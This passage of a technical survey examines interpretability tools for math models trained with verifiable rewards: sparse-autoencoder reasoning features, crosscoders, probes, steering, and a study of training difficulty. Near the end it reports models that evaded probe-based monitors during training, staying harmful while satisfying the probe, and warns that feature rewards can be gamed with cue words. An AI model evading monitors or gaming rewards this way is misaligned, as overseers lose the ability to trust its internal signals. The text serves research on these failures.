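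Feature B mostly detects the word "wait", and the entropy factor cuts its score to about a seventh of feature A's. But feature A could also be a word detector, one that covers all three groups of words. It would get the same score if it fired on "therefore" as often before false conclusions as before true ones. The scores depend heavily on which words are chosen, and the difficulty study doesn't list them.

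A feature's ReasonScore can also change when its own activations stay the same, because the score measures a share of the total. If other features weaken on reasoning words and the first sum falls from 100 to 80, feature A's score rises from 0.015 to 0.020. A rising ReasonScore during training is therefore safer to interpret alongside the raw activations.

### Testing reasoning features with cue words

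In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such features depend on particular words. They used Gemma and Llama models, including one Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each SAE, they selected the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from general web text, as measured by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by the typical spread.

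They then inserted a few of the words that activated a feature most into web text and measured its activation again. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, activation showed a statistically significant increase for 45% to 90% of the features. These percentages are generous because they include effects as small as $d=0.2$ and because each feature is classified by whichever of several insertion methods affected it most. In the 14 combinations tabulated in the paper's main results, 23% to 66% of features showed large effects ($d$ of at least 0.8).

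Ma and colleagues ran a second test on 248 features that did not respond to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, guessed what each feature detects and wrote counterexamples in up to ten rounds. Some were texts without reasoning that still activated the feature above half its usual maximum, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that lowered its activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the features met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

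Under this strict definition, a feature must activate reliably on reasoning, stay inactive when only the cue words are present, and stay active when the reasoning is reworded. Ten rounds of searching would probably turn up exceptions for many useful features, so the finding that none of the 248 features met the definition partly reflects the difficulty of the test. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning might be spread over many features, or that a feature might combine a cue word with some aspect of reasoning. The insertion result is easier to interpret, because if inserting three words into web text can activate a feature, its activation is poor evidence that the text contains reasoning.

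These percentages are for features selected by Cohen's $d$, so they don't carry over directly to ReasonScore, which could well do worse because it uses a word list to define what counts as reasoning. T-SAEs were not tested.

Sparsity itself may favour cue words. In a simplified model, Ma and colleagues write the activation during reasoning as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g.$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies when the same reasoning takes different forms, and it is spread evenly at random over $n$ other directions. Suppose the SAE charges a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of feature activation. With a perfect dictionary, the best code subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each coefficient and drops any that is smaller than that. The cue keeps $a-\lambda/2$. The varied part is divided into many small coefficients, and the expected share of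 its squared length that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt n}{2b}.$$

With $\lambda=b/2$, at most 48% survives when $n=16$ and at most 0.3% when $n=144$. The calculation leaves out how a real SAE learns its dictionary, so it shows why cue detectors might be common but doesn't prove that they are.

### One frozen dictionary for every checkpoint

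Separately trained dictionaries contain different features, so matching them between checkpoints is unreliable. The difficulty study avoids this by training one T-SAE and freezing it. The T-SAE has 24,576 features and was trained on layer 16 activations from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at step 58, the end of the run on the full MATH training set. The study then applies the same encoder to activations from earlier checkpoints and from the models trained on easy@8, medium@8 and hard@8. Each feature number refers to the same direction throughout, so its ReasonScore can be plotted over training.

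A dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint may describe earlier ones badly. It may have no entry for a direction that matters at step 2 but has disappeared by step 58. It may also make an existing feature look new. Suppose the model represents "check the result" equally strongly at both steps, but the direction turns by 60 degrees in between. An encoder aligned with the final direction picks up only half the strength at step 2, and if enough other features are stronger, the top-k rule sets this one to zero. A plot would then wrongly show the feature emerging during training.

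The same concern applies to models trained on other problem sets. The dictionary was trained on activations from the full-data run, so it may miss anything that only hard@8 training produces, or split it among features that fit it poorly. Measuring the reconstruction error for every checkpoint of every model would show how serious this is, but the difficulty study reports no such check. Training the dictionary on activations pooled from all the models and checkpoints would reduce the bias.

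If each checkpoint processes its own rollouts, a feature can become more active simply because the model now writes different words. Giving every checkpoint the same text removes that effect.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from two models at once, for example a base model and its trained version. Both process the same text. If $a^B$ and $a^R$ are their activations at the same token, a standard version computes

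$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^B_{\text{enc}}a^B+W^R_{\text{enc}}a^R+b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

$$\hat a^B=W^B_{\text{dec}}f+b^B_{\text{dec}},\qquad \hat a^R=W^R_{\text{dec}}f+b^R_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has one activation but two directions, $v^B_j$ for the base model and $v^R_j$ for the trained one. Their relative lengths show where the feature is used:

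$$\rho_j=\frac{\lVert v^B_j\rVert}{\lVert v^B_j\rVert+\lVert v^R_j\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means only the base model uses the feature, a value near 0.5 that both do, and a value near 0 that only the trained model does. Neither model's activations have to fit a dictionary made for the other, which is the main advantage over a frozen SAE.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and its base model. They warn that sorting features by these lengths is imperfect. The distilled model learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions, so its features may also differ from those RLVR produces.

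A crosscoder can easily miss small changes between models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, which depends mostly on common features that both models share. A rare feature that only one model uses adds little to reconstruction, so it is seldom among the limited number of features that can be active at once, even if it strongly affects behaviour.

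Their remedy reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models. If $z_\Delta$ contains only the activations of these reserved features, an additional loss makes them predict the change in activation:

$$L_\Delta=\big\lVert (a^R-a^B)-(W^R_{\text{dec}}-W^B_{\text{dec}})z_\Delta\big\rVert^2.$$

The method was tested on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a specific quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. It found features that controlled the quirk, which earlier crosscoders had not found. None of the ten models had gone through RLVR. A short RLVR run with a KL penalty may also change a model only slightly, and an ordinary crosscoder could then miss some of the changes.

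### Probes

A probe looks for one thing that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations, labels each one, and fits a simple classifier. To find out whether the network represents the correctness of its solution, the labels could come from the answer checker. A linear probe then estimates

$$P(\text{correct}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}},$$

where $w$ is a learned direction and $c$ a learned constant. The researcher measures its accuracy on activations that played no part in the fitting. Hu and colleagues describe studies that used linear probes in this way to find signs of correctness in particular layers.

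Probes take little compute and need no dictionary, but they can learn something other than what the label is meant to capture. If most correct solutions come from easy problems, a probe can predict correctness by detecting easy problems. Testing it on correct and wrong rollouts for the same problem rules this out. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it.

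As with an SAE, researchers can use one frozen probe for all checkpoints or train a new one for each. A frozen probe can lose accuracy because the direction that represents the information has changed, even if the information is still there. Training new probes avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the network still represents the information in the same way.

### Reading a direction as words

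The logit lens translates a direction into the words it promotes. At the end of a language model, a matrix $U$ turns the final activation into one score per token, and a higher score makes the token more likely. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and this matrix directly to a feature's direction:

$$\ell_j=U\,\mathrm{norm}(v_j).$$

The highest entries of $\ell_j$ mark the words the feature would most directly promote. In the difficulty study, one feature reinforced by training on the full MATH set promotes "same", "identical" and "equal", so the paper labels it "equality".

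The logit lens skips every layer between the SAE and the output. If a feature works by changing what those layers do, its list of promoted words may be meaningless, or readable but miss the feature's main function. The logit lens also shows what a feature promotes, which can differ from what activates it. For example, a feature that fires on the words "we can write" might promote mathematical symbols. Labels are better supported when they draw on both the promoted words and the passages that activate the feature most strongly, though neither shows that the model needs the feature to solve a problem.

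### Removing, replacing and adding activations

Interventions test whether a feature affects the output. The simplest is ablation, which sets a feature to zero. Let $M$ be some property of the output. Troitskii and colleagues used the total probability of "wait" as the next token, counting its different spellings. Feature $j$'s effect is then

$$m_j=M-M(f_j\leftarrow 0).$$

Ablating all 32,768 features separately on their 620 texts would have required over 20 million runs of the model. They instead used the gradient of $M$ with respect to the trained model's activation:

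$$m_j\approx f_j\,\big(v^R_j\cdot\nabla_{a^R}M\big).$$

Gradient-based attribution estimates every feature's effect on the network's output for a text from one forward and one backward pass. It treats the network as linear near the current activation, so it can be wrong for features with large effects. It is therefore sensible to check the highest-ranked features by ablating them separately.

Ablation can also make a feature look essential because of how the SAE divided up the activation. When several features jointly rebuild one very large direction, the parts of them that lie outside that direction cancel out, and removing one feature upsets the cancellation. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the outside part of each top feature, which left the large direction intact. This caused 88% to 100% of the damage done by removing the whole feature.

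Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run and needs no dictionary. In the marble problem, the answer is 7 with three yellow marbles and 6 with one. A researcher can run the model on both versions, copy an activation at the number word from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes from 6 to 7. If it does, that activation carries information the model uses to get the answer. Repeating this at each layer and token shows where the information travels. A researcher can also copy activations from a trained checkpoint into the base model while both process the same problem. Patching may miss information that the network stores in several places, and mixing two runs can create a state that neither would reach alone.

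Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Troitskii and colleagues used

$$a\leftarrow a+\alpha\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert v_j\rVert}\,v_j.$$

At $\alpha=1.5$, the added vector is one and a half times as long as the activation. The experiment added this vector during the first 100 tokens of solutions to 100 MATH-500 problems, testing four features one at a time. Accuracy was 81% without steering and 84%, 81%, 79% and 61% with it, and the median solution length rose by between 21% and 45%. Some features changed the model's approach, such as by sending it back to the start of the problem. Strengthening several others only made it repeat "wait", which suggests that those features represent the word.

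A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues steered a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with each of its three top-ranked "reasoning" features, at twice the feature's maximum activation. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call the changes minimal in their abstract, but the first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have stopped producing usable answers, in which case the fall is weak evidence about whether the features take part in reasoning. Steering with random directions of the same length would help show whether the fall is specific to these features, because a strong enough push in almost any direction can damage the output.

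## What features change when the training problems are easy, medium or hard

In the difficulty study, researchers applied one frozen T-SAE to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B models trained with GRPO on easy@8, medium@8 or hard@8 problems, and tracked each feature's ReasonScore during training. They conclude that easy problems reinforce calculation and quick answers, medium problems reinforce methods such as substituting and simplifying, and hard problems bring in many new features while weakening existing ones. This would help explain why medium@8 gave better test scores than hard@8, but the feature measurements are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear from the headline counts.

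### Features that emerge at only one difficulty

A feature counts as emerging only under hard@8, for example, if it passes three tests:

1. During hard@8 training, the rank correlation between its ReasonScore and the training step is above 0.55. (The correlation is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint and 0 if it has no trend.)
2. Its gain from the early to the late checkpoints is in the top 0.5%.
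3. In both of the other runs, the correlation is below 0.30 and the gain is at most half as large.

The researchers then used the logit lens to find the words that each feature promotes.

| Training set | Emerging features | Words promoted by the readable ones |
|---|---|---|
| easy@8 | 5 | One feature: "lemma", "claim", "formal", "indeed" |
| medium@8 | 4 | One feature: "forth", "us"; another reflects a Chinese question template |
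| hard@8 | 35 | Five features: "implies" and "conclude"; "denote" and "assume"; "achievable" and "constructions"; "strengthening"; "maximize" |

The main text presents the 35 features as evidence that hard problems are "mechanistically rich". But the appendix describes the hard-only features, apart from the five in the table, as promoting rare or low-mass tokens and calls them "most likely statistical artifacts". That leaves five readable features for hard problems, compared with about one each for easy and medium problems, out of 24,576 in the dictionary.

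The third test also tends to give the highest count to the run least like the others. Easy@8 and medium@8 problems overlap heavily in success rate, so they probably change the model in similar ways. A feature that both runs strengthen counts for neither, so both counts can be low even if each run strengthened many features. A high count for hard@8 therefore means that this run differed from the other two, not necessarily that the model learned more from it.

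The count also depends on the exact thresholds. A feature with a correlation of 0.56 under hard@8 and 0.29 elsewhere can count, while one with 0.95 and 0.31 can't. The study reports no counts for other thresholds and no repeated runs. Repeats would be especially useful for hard@8, where few groups have mixed rewards and a few lucky successes could determine the direction in which the network changes. Another random seed might produce a different set of 35 features, or far fewer.

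ReasonScore could also inflate the count, because a feature's score can rise when other features weaken. The study reports that hard@8 weakens the most features, and that its 35 emerging features rise together more closely than those of the other runs. A shrinking total would produce this shared rise. Plotting the raw activations would show whether that happened.

### What the features respond to

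The study also tracked features in the runs that trained on one problem at a time. It presents two features for each difficulty as representative. The numbers are correlations between ReasonScore and training step.

| Feature | Text on which it is active | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | "=" in "4 · 2 = 8" | Rises | Falls | −0.77 |
| 2812 | "There" in "There are 9 such numbers" | Rises | Falls | −0.91 |
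| 1411 | "Multiplying", "substituting", "Simplifying" | Rises slightly | +0.79 | −0.24 |
| 19772 | "we", "find", "is", "solving" | Rises slightly | +0.81 | −0.67 |
| 24299 | "Therefore", "so", "it", "they", dollar signs | −0.59 | −0.47 | +0.83 |
| 3169 | "is" | −0.53 | −0.57 | +0.44 |

The researchers interpreted the features that changed with easy problems as representing turning an expression into a number and stating a count. They interpreted those for medium problems as representing carrying out a solution, and those for hard problems as representing filler that appears in long explanations whether or not the reasoning is valid. Training on the whole hard@8 set similarly strengthened features for connectives, "is", letters that label points in a diagram, and LaTeX subscripts.

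The correlations measure how steadily a score changes, so a tiny but steady change can give a value near 1. Some correlations are also weak. For the "is" feature, the correlation is only 0.44 in training on hard problems, which would not meet the study's own threshold for an emerging feature.

The labels are a bigger problem, because the same kind of word counts as reasoning in one run and as filler in another. The study classes feature 19772, which responds to "is" among other words, as problem-solving, but it classes feature 3169, which also responds to "is", as filler. It treats stronger conclusion connectives as a sign of better reasoning after medium@8 training, but treats a feature for "Therefore" and "so" as a sign of empty text after training on hard problems. Knowing which runs gave good test scores may have influenced these labels. It would be fairer to have someone label the features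 without knowing which run strengthened them.

Hard problems can appear to bring in both advanced deduction and filler partly because the two labels are assigned differently. The deduction labels are based on the words a feature promotes, and the filler labels on the words where it is active. A feature that is active on "Therefore" and promotes "conclude" would get both labels. Neither method checks whether the deduction in the model's output is valid.

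Some differences may reflect the problems' topics rather than their difficulty. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, a small model did much worse on geometry than on algebra. The problems that the model fails in all eight attempts probably include a lot of geometry, and training on geometry will change how a model handles the letters in diagrams. Comparing easy and hard problems within one subject would separate the two effects.

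The researchers use the filler features to explain why responses get longer during training on hard problems. This explanation can't hold for hard problems in general, because responses in the study's geometry run shrank to little more than bare answers.

### Weakened features and shared features

According to the study, medium@8 strengthened the most reasoning features and weakened relatively few. Easy@8 caused milder changes. Hard@8 weakened the most features, though it also strengthened many. The researchers infer that hard problems can overwrite existing reasoning mechanisms.

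If so, the damage barely shows in the test scores. The model's average over the five tests was about a point higher after hard@8 training than before. Counting weakened features doesn't measure how much each one fell, so hard@8 may have weakened many features only slightly. The weakened features may also have been unimportant for solving the test problems, and ablating them could show whether they were.

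Other features grew stronger under every training set. The study describes them as basic features for defining variables, linking causes and stating conclusions, but the table it cites doesn't identify them, because it duplicates the table comparing the T-SAE with an ordinary SAE. The shared features' average ReasonScore peaked earliest under easy@8. It grew most slowly and ended lowest under hard@8, with the full training set in between.

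The slow growth under hard@8 is expected, because fewer mixed groups give the model fewer useful updates, so most things in the network should change more slowly. But faster growth doesn't reliably mean better test results. Shared features grew faster under easy@8 than under the full set, yet the full set gave the better average on the tests.

In runs that trained on a single hard problem, some problems raised the MATH-500 score and others lowered it. The main text reports that the helpful problems tend to strengthen reasoning features, while the harmful ones tend to suppress them or amplify surface patterns. This would be valuable evidence because all these problems belong to the same difficulty class. But the appendix section cited in support describes a single pattern for hard problems as a group and doesn't compare the helpful with the harmful ones.

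### Thirteen features described as new

The study's strongest claim concerns 13 features in the run on the full MATH training set. Across 29 checkpoints, from step 2 to step 58, their ReasonScores start near zero and rise. The researchers conclude that training built these features from scratch. They highlight four:

- Feature 1521 is active on "The final answer is" followed by a box.
- Feature 21354 is active at the head of structured solutions, as in "Identify the condition" or "Determine the angles".
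- Feature 17778 is active on "we can write" before a new equation.
- Feature 13012 is active on words that introduce a step, such as "test", "using" and "start".

The smooth, shared rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose features that began near zero and ended clearly above it, and the average of such features has to rise. The dictionary was also fitted to the model at step 58, so it may miss earlier versions of the same features.

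A feature can be active and still have a ReasonScore of zero. Suppose a feature accounts for 2% of all activation on reasoning words and 1% on other tokens, with an entropy factor of 0.5. Its score is $0.02\times0.5-0.01=0$, although it may be among the most active features in the dictionary. If training made it respond more evenly to the different groups of reasoning words, its score would rise with no increase in its average activation. The study takes the low early scores as proof that the 13 features were hardly active, but it would need to report their activations to show this.

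The first checkpoint comes after two training steps, so the comparison also leaves out the base model. Two steps probably changed little, but running the base model through the same dictionary would have been easy.

At least one of the four features, feature 1521, corresponds to a behaviour the model had before RLVR. Wang and colleagues found that the same base model already put its answer in a box in 60% of its MATH-500 solutions. The feature may have become stronger or more selective as training made boxed answers more common.

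The other labels resemble some that have failed closer testing. Ma and colleagues examined features that separated reasoning from ordinary text and didn't respond to inserted cue words. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given" and "The problem asks". Features 21354 and 17778 may well respond to similar phrases, but nobody has tested them for this.

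### Reversing a hard problem

The study then tries two methods for getting more out of hard problems, and offers them as a check on the functional role of the features. The first rewrites each hard@8 problem so that the model works backwards from the answer:

1. Replace one number in the problem with an unknown, $z$.
2. Write one version that states the original answer as a fact and asks for $z$.
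3. Write a second version that keeps the original question, adds its answer at the end and asks for $z$.
4. Repeat this for every number, so a problem with $m$ numbers gives up to $2m$ new ones.

In the paper's example, $a$ and $b$ are the roots of $x^2-mx+2=0$, while $a+1/b$ and $b+1/a$ are the roots of $x^2-px+q=0$. The task is to find $q$. The constant term of such an equation is the product of its roots, so $ab=2$ and

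$$q=\left(a+\frac1b\right)\left(b+\frac1a\right)=ab+2+\frac1{ab}=\frac92.$$

Replacing the 2 with $z$ gives a problem in which $ab=z$ and $q=9/2$. The model has to solve

$$z+2+\frac1z=\frac92,$$

which has two solutions, $z=2$ and $z=\tfrac12$. The stored answer is 2, so a model that correctly answers ½ gets no reward.

Replacing the 1 in $1/b$ gives $q=3+\tfrac32z$, so $z=1$. Replacing the 1 in $1/a$ gives the same equation. With two versions of each, four of the six new problems have the answer 1, and the model could earn the reward on those four by guessing 1. The original answer, 9/2, is much harder to guess. Rewriting therefore raises the number of successes partly by making correct guesses more likely. Hard problems are already risky because answer-only rewards also reward lucky guesses.

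Wrong labels also carry over. In the pills problem, one day's pills cost \$41 and the stored total is also 41. Replacing the 14 days with $z$ gives a problem whose correct answer is 1, but the stored answer would be 14.

The method follows the logic of using easier, related problems, and it needs no stronger model or human solution. But we can learn little about features from it, because it doesn't use them. If it works, that supports the idea that hard problems need more mixed groups, regardless of the T-SAE results.

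### Weighting tokens and breaking ties with features

The second method, RFGO, does use the features. Its first part gives more weight to tokens that precede large changes in the reasoning features. The change in sentence $k$ of a rollout is

$$D_k=\sum_{j\in F}\left|\bar z_{k,j}-\bar z^{\text{ref}}_{k,j}\right|.$$

$F$ is the chosen set of reasoning features, $\bar z_{k,j}$ is feature $j$'s average activation over the sentence in the current model, and $\bar z^{\text{ref}}_{k,j}$ is the same average in the starting model. RFGO turns these values into multipliers between 0.8 and 1.2.

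If three sentences have $D$ values of 2, 2 and 5, subtracting their mean gives −1, −1 and +2. When each further sentence counts for 90% of the one before, the sums from each sentence onwards are −0.28, 0.8 and 2. With a strength of 0.1, the multipliers are 0.97, 1.08 and 1.20. The multipliers are meant to credit tokens that lead to later changes in the features, but here the first sentence is slightly discounted and the sentence with the large change gets the most weight.

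The second part applies when every rollout in a group has earned the same reward. RFGO then replaces the reward with the average activity of the reasoning features,

$$R_i=\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\sum_{j\in F}\omega_j\,z_{i,t,j},$$

where $z_{i,t,j}$ is feature $j$'s activation at token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $\omega_j$ is a weight based on the feature's ReasonScore.

This tie-breaker has a strong effect even when rewards differ only slightly, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation and so removes their scale. Suppose eight wrong rollouts with almost identical feature activity score 0.500, 0.501 and so on up to 0.507. Their advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53. Training then makes four of the wrong answers more likely, and the updates are as strong as they would be in a group with both right and wrong answers.

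Zero-variance groups are also common, making up 59% of the groups in the MATH run that Yu and colleagues logged. With RFGO, the features would have determined the direction of most updates in that run.

### Scores that differ between tables

The study gives the results of both methods in one table and its main results in another. The two tables disagree about their common baselines for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

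| Training | AMC | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, main results | 39.76 | 65.00 | 3.33 | 15.81 | 30.65 | 30.91 |
| hard@8, main results | 43.37 | 64.00 | 3.33 | 16.54 | 32.14 | 31.88 |
| hard@8, methods table | 39.76 | 65.00 | 3.33 | 15.81 | 30.65 | 30.91 |
| Full set, main results | 50.76 | 70.00 | 10.00 | 23.90 | 33.48 | 37.63 |
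| Full set, methods table | 40.96 | 72.20 | 10.00 | 25.37 | 34.82 | 36.67 |
| Rewritten hard@8 | 43.37 | 68.40 | 13.33 | 26.47 | 32.74 | 36.86 |
| RFGO | 44.56 | 72.00 | 16.67 | 25.00 | 33.78 | 38.40 |

The hard@8 row in the methods table matches the untrained model on every test, so it's almost certainly a copying error. Using the hard@8 scores from the main results reduces rewriting's gain from 5.95 to 4.98 points. Three more solved AIME problems and a large rise in the Minerva score account for four-fifths of the remaining gain. The Minerva score also rose in every single-problem run that earned any reward, perhaps because the model learned to present its answers properly. The MATH-500 gain of 4.4 points, or 22 problems, is better evidence that rewriting helps.

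The study doesn't show that training on backward problems teaches the model to solve the original ones, because it doesn't report how often the model learned to solve the hard@8 problems as first posed. Rewriting also multiplies the number of different problems, and the study doesn't compare the rewritten set with an equally large one made in another way.

RFGO's average is 1.73 points above the full-set baseline reported in the methods table, but only 0.77 above the one in the main results, and solving one more AIME problem would raise the average by about that much. AIME is the only benchmark where RFGO beats both versions of the baseline, by two problems. Plain GRPO trained on medium@8 averaged 38.08, almost the same as RFGO.

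The difference between the two full-set rows may be another error. An AMC score of 50.76 doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 83, the test size that fits the study's other AMC scores. If the rows instead come from two separate runs, the same training can vary by about a point in average score and by nearly ten points on AMC. RFGO's lead of 0.77 points over the better run would then be smaller than the gap between the two runs.

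The study also doesn't make clear whether RFGO was trained on hard@8 or on the full set. An average of 38.40 from hard@8 alone would be impressive, but RFGO would still depend indirectly on the full-set run, because its dictionary comes from a model that had finished that training. It would also need the computation of both runs.

RFGO has not been compared with a version that uses randomly chosen features, so any gain could come from giving silent groups some signal, whatever the features represent. *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, a LessWrong post, tries a related comparison on a small scale. It trained a model on 500 GSM8K questions and tested it on 100 others. Rewarding SAE features as well as correct answers gave 76%, against 74% for correct answers alone. Rewarding a raw activation direction that correlated with correctness scored 11 points below the SAE version.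 The 2-point gap is only two questions, and all the runs used one seed, so only the 11-point gap deserves attention. It suggests that a direction can predict correct answers and still be a harmful reward, perhaps because it also tracks length, style and problem difficulty.

### What a model learns when a feature is the reward

The researchers warn that rewarding feature activity without a checker could favour text that merely looks like reasoning. But RFGO uses the feature reward only in groups where the checker can't tell the rollouts apart, so the checker can't prevent this.

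The study found the "filler" features for "Therefore" and "is" because their ReasonScores rose during training on hard problems. RFGO derives its feature weights from ReasonScore, so unless someone removes such features by hand, it could reward the text that the study regards as a symptom of bad training. This isn't surprising, because *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, by Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, builds ReasonScore on the vocabulary that reasoning models typically use.

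Even amplifying such features directly may not improve reasoning. When Ma and colleagues amplified three top-ranked features one at a time in a Gemma model, its AIME accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with the first and 10.0% with the second, and was unchanged with the third. This doesn't prove the features irrelevant, because strong amplification can damage a model in other ways, but it gives no reason to expect that amplifying them helps.

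Experiments on other behaviours show that a model can satisfy an internal measure without changing as intended. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to move their activations to the harmless side of a probe's boundary. When the probe stayed frozen, the activations crossed the boundary and the training loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests.

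Updating the probe after every training step worked better. Harmful compliance fell, but the models rarely learned to refuse. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish", and many other responses were broken text. The probe penalised harmful content but contained no information about what a good answer would be. In a separate experiment on honesty, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

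RFGO's T-SAE is also frozen, but the risk is different. In the probe experiments, the gradient passed through the activations, so training could change them directly. RFGO uses the activations only to score finished rollouts, then trains the model to make high-scoring text more likely. The easiest way for the model to score higher is therefore to write more text that activates the features, so it will learn to write cue words if the features respond to them.

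Models can learn to evade the internal measure during reinforcement learning too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during such training, while probes that used attention or took the maximum over tokens were harder to evade.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, add a feature's score to the reward or subtract it when training on human-style preferences. To test subtraction, they planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in the training data, and it substantially reduced how often the model showed them. They also use their methods to make a model more playful. For a goal like that, displaying the trait reliably is enough, but a model that reliably sounds as if it is reasoning may still get the answer wrong. Subtraction might suit RLVR better,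 for example by penalising filler features, though the model could then switch to other filler.

A feature reward is more likely to work when its designers first check it against the behaviour they want. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to correct its own false claims. They fitted their reward probes to judgements from a stronger model with web search. The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by changing how it represents the same text. They also checked whether the model was cheating in an obvious way, by making fewer claims, and found that it made about 63 per response both before and after training.

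Prasad and colleagues' system produced 58% fewer false claims, but most of the reduction came from detecting and correcting them while the model was writing. Without this step, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims. They acknowledge that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

RFGO, by contrast, reads the features from the model being trained and selects them with a word list instead of testing them against correct and incorrect reasoning. A simple check would be to use the mixed groups from ordinary training to see whether rollouts with more active reasoning features are more often right than other rollouts on the same problem. If they aren't, there is no basis for ranking the silent groups by those features.

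## Whether training adds new reasoning or amplifies what was there

RLVR can raise a model's score by teaching it to solve new problems or by making it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. To distinguish between these, some researchers give the base model hundreds of attempts, which shows whether it could already produce correct answers. Others compare the network before and after training, which can show whether the information and features it uses were already there. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, because a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and finding a feature doesn't show how the model uses it.

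### Hundreds of attempts per problem

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k for trained models and their base models, with k reaching into the hundreds. They argued that if training adds new reasoning, the trained model should still lead when both models get many attempts. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each before and after GRPO on GSM8K and MATH.

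The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. Programming and visual problems gave similar results. In a training run done for the study, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

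Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 because the two measures are sensitive to changes on different problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of its attempts and another on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 40%, but the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on Minerva, where more problems had success rates near 100% after training and more had no success at all.

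Some successes over many attempts are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get the right answer to 23% of the problems at k = 256. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six, too few problems to conclude much. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

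Memorised answers could also help a Qwen base model at large k. They are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it also appeared with Llama and on the Minerva benchmark, which Qwen2.5-Math shows little sign of having memorised.

Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the base model's output distribution already contains the trained model's reasoning paths. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical solutions. But an average can hide a few decisive steps that the base model would rarely take. Making five tokens in a 500-token solution a hundred times less likely raises its perplexity by under 5%, but makes the whole solution ten billion times less likely.

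By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate the solutions of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every k. The limit therefore comes from how RLVR trains a network rather than from what a network of that size can represent.

### Evidence that training can reach further

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, cite two 2025 papers on the other side of the dispute. *ProRL* reports that prolonged training can expand the set of problems a model solves, and Wen and colleagues report that RLVR encourages correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result.

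The most direct test of whether training adds new reasoning uses problems that the base model has never been observed to solve. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary GRPO more than quadrupled pass@16 on problems that the base model had failed 128 times. That is a real gain, but a base model often needs hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained one, so a comparison at 16 attempts can't show that training expanded the set of problems the model can solve.

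Results with 256 attempts per problem are mixed. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO beat the base model on one of three tests and fell behind it on the other two. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training, a gain of three problems out of 128. The claim that RLVR always narrows the range of problems a model can solve is therefore too strong, but these small gains don't show that it reliably widens that range.

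### Choosing a better method more often

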